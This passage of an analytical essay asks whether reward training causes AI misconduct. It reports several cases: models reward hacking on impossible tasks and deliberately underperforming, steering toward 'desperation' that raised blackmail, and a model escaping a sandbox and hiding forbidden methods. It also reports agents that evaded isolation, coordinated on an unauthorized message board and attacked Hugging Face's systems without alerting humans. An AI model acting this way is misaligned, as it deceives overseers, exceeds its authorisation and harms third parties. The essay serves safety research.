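| Solvable | Solves it honestly | 50% | 99.98% |
| Solvable | Cheats | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Solvable | Fails honestly | 49.99% | Under 0.01% |
| Impossible | Cheats | 0.01% | 69% |
| Impossible | Fails honestly | 99.99% | 31% |

The same rewards make the model more successful on the solvable task and leave cheating very rare, but on the impossible task they turn cheating from a one-in-10,000 event into the usual response. Optimists could accurately say that training selected a behavior the model already had, because it cheated occasionally at the start. Critics could also accurately say that training pulled the model away from its values.

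Cheating would instead stay at one in 10,000 if every honest failure came with a report that the task is impossible, and that report earned the same reward as a pass. The amount of cheating therefore depends largely on how many broken tasks developers include and how much they reward such reports.

The table treats each task separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit learned on impossible tasks may spread to the rest. In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues cite recent experiments in which this happened. They think a model can learn from harmless-looking shortcuts to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this can develop into deception, some of which survives later safety training. This resembles emergent misalignment, but it is their interpretation of other people's experiments, and they don't say how often ordinary training has this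 effect.

Cosmos Institute cites a 2024 study in which models tended to return to their pre-training behaviour when further training removed or contradicted their post-training. This suggests that behaviour learned in post-training is easily undone. An optimist might hope that this includes cheating learned late in training, but it would also include much of a model's good behaviour, which comes from post-training too.

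A model that starts with good values may lose them if training keeps rewarding answers that look good over answers that are good. Developers can stop training before the model learns to fool its grader, but only if they know when that will happen. While the model is too weak to fool the grader, its attempts get no reward, so training doesn't reinforce them. Once it is capable enough to succeed, the problem could appear quite suddenly.

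### Cheating and desperation

Some of the mechanisms behind cheating do seem to come from human text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of activity that correspond to emotions. The paper does not claim that the model feels anything.

As Anthropic explains, the researchers took 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and asked the model to write short stories about characters experiencing each one. They then fed the stories back through the model, recorded its internal activity, and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. Across a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion.

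When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test, and when they weakened the "calm" vector, it cut corners. In another experiment, which The Decoder describes, the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time. It could game the tests but couldn't pass them legitimately. As its attempts failed, activation of the "desperate" vector rose steadily.

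Anthropic's researchers think the model largely inherited these representations from its training data. Cosmos Institute takes this as support for its view, because a model that cheats when a representation of desperation is active seems to be drawing on what people have written about desperate people. It adds that the remedies, such as clearer instructions, better review, and rewards for honestly reporting partial failure, may also be familiar from human workplaces.

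*World Properties without World Models* (2026) casts doubt on part of the evidence. Its test used static word vectors, which are lists of numbers that record which words each word tends to appear near and stay the same in every sentence. Averaging these vectors was enough to identify the emotion in a story, even on new topics and when the writer was not allowed to name the emotion, because a story about fear contains words typical of fear even without the word "afraid". Reading an emotion from a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model has a concept of it. This criticism doesn't apply to the steering experiments, which are more important here because they changed what the model did. However, Anthropic ran the blackmail test on an earlier, unreleased version of the model, and says the released one rarely behaves this way.

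It is also possible that human text supplied the representation of desperation and training for results taught the model how to respond to it. A model that repeatedly failed at impossible tasks and earned rewards by cheating could learn to treat "desperate" as a cue to cheat. Researchers could check this by steering the model with the same vector before and after training for results. If steering increased cheating by the same amount both times, the connection between desperation and cheating probably came from the text.

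### The attack on Hugging Face

Both sides also need to explain a much larger failure from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many of them got around these restrictions and began exchanging messages. Without any person telling them to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

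In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment.

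OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. They look a lot like the impossible task in the table, where honest work earns nothing.

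OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved. As the run went on, agents tried more and more often to search for hidden files or evaluation code, inspect system settings and probe the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what happened in July. Unauthorized communication between agents also rose during training, and OpenAI believes it began when agents generalised from exercises in which they were meant to cooperate.

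This rise is the most direct evidence for the critics' argument, because the misconduct grew while developers were rewarding results. But OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a similar run in which cheating earned nothing. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of greater capability, which lets a model find more ways to cheat. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

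An optimist may also ask whether the main model had finished training, since it was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Willison infers that developers add safety behaviours much later in the process, which would explain why so little held the agents back. Wijk and colleagues understood that nobody had built the model to misbehave or trained it simply to help with any request, but OpenAI withheld some details of its training. If the model had received little training on values, its conduct is weaker evidence about models that received more.

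This defence doesn't cover every agent. About 5 percent of those involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, although OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Fortune (2026) reports that in METR's separate tests of programming ability, the same model tried to cheat so often that METR couldn't confidently measure its ability.

### What the agents were after

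The two reports emphasise different motives. OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions online were a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. By then most agents already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version didn't check how answers were obtained. Many agents kept going for days, though this could not have raised their scores.

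The investigators had an AI system label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
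| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 percent. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, also says the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for much of their analysis, and they describe AI agents as often unreliable analysts.

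The behavior in the third row resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence. Two-thirds of these agents showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials, although they had started out only trying to pass a test. According to OpenAI, some stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group.

But the agents didn't protect themselves the way the theory predicts. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. One agreed to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left, reasoning that the sacrifice was rational. This behavior makes more sense if the agents had taken on a shared goal than if each was trying to maximize its own score.

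The agents' learned values had not disappeared. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, some called it unethical, and a few withdrew. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. None tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Most of the deception the investigators saw was aimed at the automated scorer and security checks, and very little at people.

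These agents represented human norms well enough to discuss them, but the norms rarely stopped them. They failed to act on learned values when they faced an impossible task and many of their peers were doing the wrong thing. Their surroundings seem to have mattered a great deal. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions normally used in ChatGPT. This offers optimists some comfort, but it also means that the models' good conduct depended heavily on their surroundings.

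### Human or alien?

People had been arguing about what such failures reveal well before July 2026. On the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs have "alien drives", which push them in strange directions that only mostly coincide with being helpful. As Barnett and colleagues quote them, they give six kinds of evidence:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
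- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in an invented scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and his co-authors answer that all six are "distinctly human". Hitler was a real person, and people flatter, cheat and blackmail. They add that most chatbots, like most people, don't behave like this most of the time.

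Yudkowsky and Soares compare alien drives with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice, while Barnett and his co-authors compare alien drives with human ones. The same list could count against the theory that niceness is easy and still fit human drives better than alien ones.

Cosmos Institute makes a similar case about Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described in April 2026. In testing, the model appeared to underperform on purpose on one evaluation to look less suspicious. It also broke out of a restricted environment and posted the details on obscure public websites. When another model rejected its work, it tried to attack that model. In rare cases it found an answer by a forbidden method, then re-solved the problem by a permitted one to avoid detection. Cosmos Institute thinks these are the failings of a person under pressure, who takes shortcuts and worries about how she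 looks to her assessors. It finds no sign of a coherent alien objective behind them.

The comparison is apt, but people have done so many things that we can find a human parallel for nearly any misconduct. Even the agents that kept working after they had the right answer resemble a student who has stolen the answer key and worries that he will have to show his working. "Alien drives" could explain just as much, since nobody has said what an alien drive would make a model do on a programming test. If both theories can explain any result, the results can't help us choose between them.

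Suppose someone thinks a model might be reliably decent, might have human drives (including the bad ones), or might have alien drives. She then sees it cheat on an impossible programming task.

| View | Credence before | Chance of cheating on this view | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably decent | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Human drives | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Alien drives | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

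The first view becomes much less likely, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's point against easy niceness. But the likelihood ratio between human and alien drives is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 2. Six such failures wouldn't change those odds, because 1^6 is still 1. If each failure were 1.2 times as likely under human drives, and the six were independent, the odds would rise about threefold, to roughly 9 to 2. The six aren't fully independent, however, since several involve models from the same company.

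### What would tell them apart

Telling the views apart requires a situation in which they predict different behaviour. One possible test is to give a model an impossible task and a clear, respectable way to say that it can't be done. A person who cheats because she is desperate will often take that option. A model with a strong drive to pass the check would be more likely to keep trying to pass it.

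Suppose the odds are 3 to 2 that the model has human drives rather than alien ones, and that the chance it takes the way out is 0.6 if its drives are human and 0.2 if they are alien. If it takes the way out, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the odds rise to 9 to 2. If it carries on cheating, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 1/2, and the odds fall to 3 to 4.

The test works only if developers haven't already rewarded the model for stopping. If they had, a model that cared only about reward would stop too. This condition will be harder to meet in future, because since July OpenAI has been expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. That is a sensible fix, and the earlier calculation suggests why it could work, but it will make a model's good behaviour on impossible tasks weaker evidence of its motives.

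Easy tasks might be revealing too. People who cheat under pressure have less reason to do so when the honest solution is easy. If a model cheats just as readily on problems it could solve honestly, with no sign of the "desperate" pattern, it probably picked up the habit from training for results, not from human data.

Whether we call a drive human or alien may not matter much for the question about training, though. The wish to satisfy an examiner appears throughout human writing, and training for results can still make it far stronger than it is in most people. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one pre-trained model different amounts of training on tasks with the same loopholes, then observing them on unrelated tasks. Optimists should expect the copies to behave much alike on the unrelated tasks. If cheating and concealment rose steadily with the amount of training and spread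 to those tasks, that would strongly support the critics' causal argument.

### Human failings at scale

Even if every failure so far has been humanlike, a powerful system with human failings could still cause a catastrophe. An employee who cuts corners is one person working at human speed. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and those that found the message board could build on one another's work.

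Large numbers also make rare failings likely to occur somewhere. Suppose that each agent independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting something like the message board. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86.

One agent set up the main message board while looking for help with its impossible task, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. Barnett and colleagues are right that most conversations with chatbots go well, but this is less reassuring when one agent's lapse can draw in hundreds of others.

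They do take reward hacking seriously. They think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, and that developers will have time to correct them. The July attack is an early test of that expectation, with mixed results. People stopped the agents, the damage was limited, and OpenAI paused some of its training and began changing its methods. But one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that was. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring the models' reasoning on these tests. The company says the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. About seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert that led OpenAI to the attack, and a more capable group of agents could do far more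 damage in that time.
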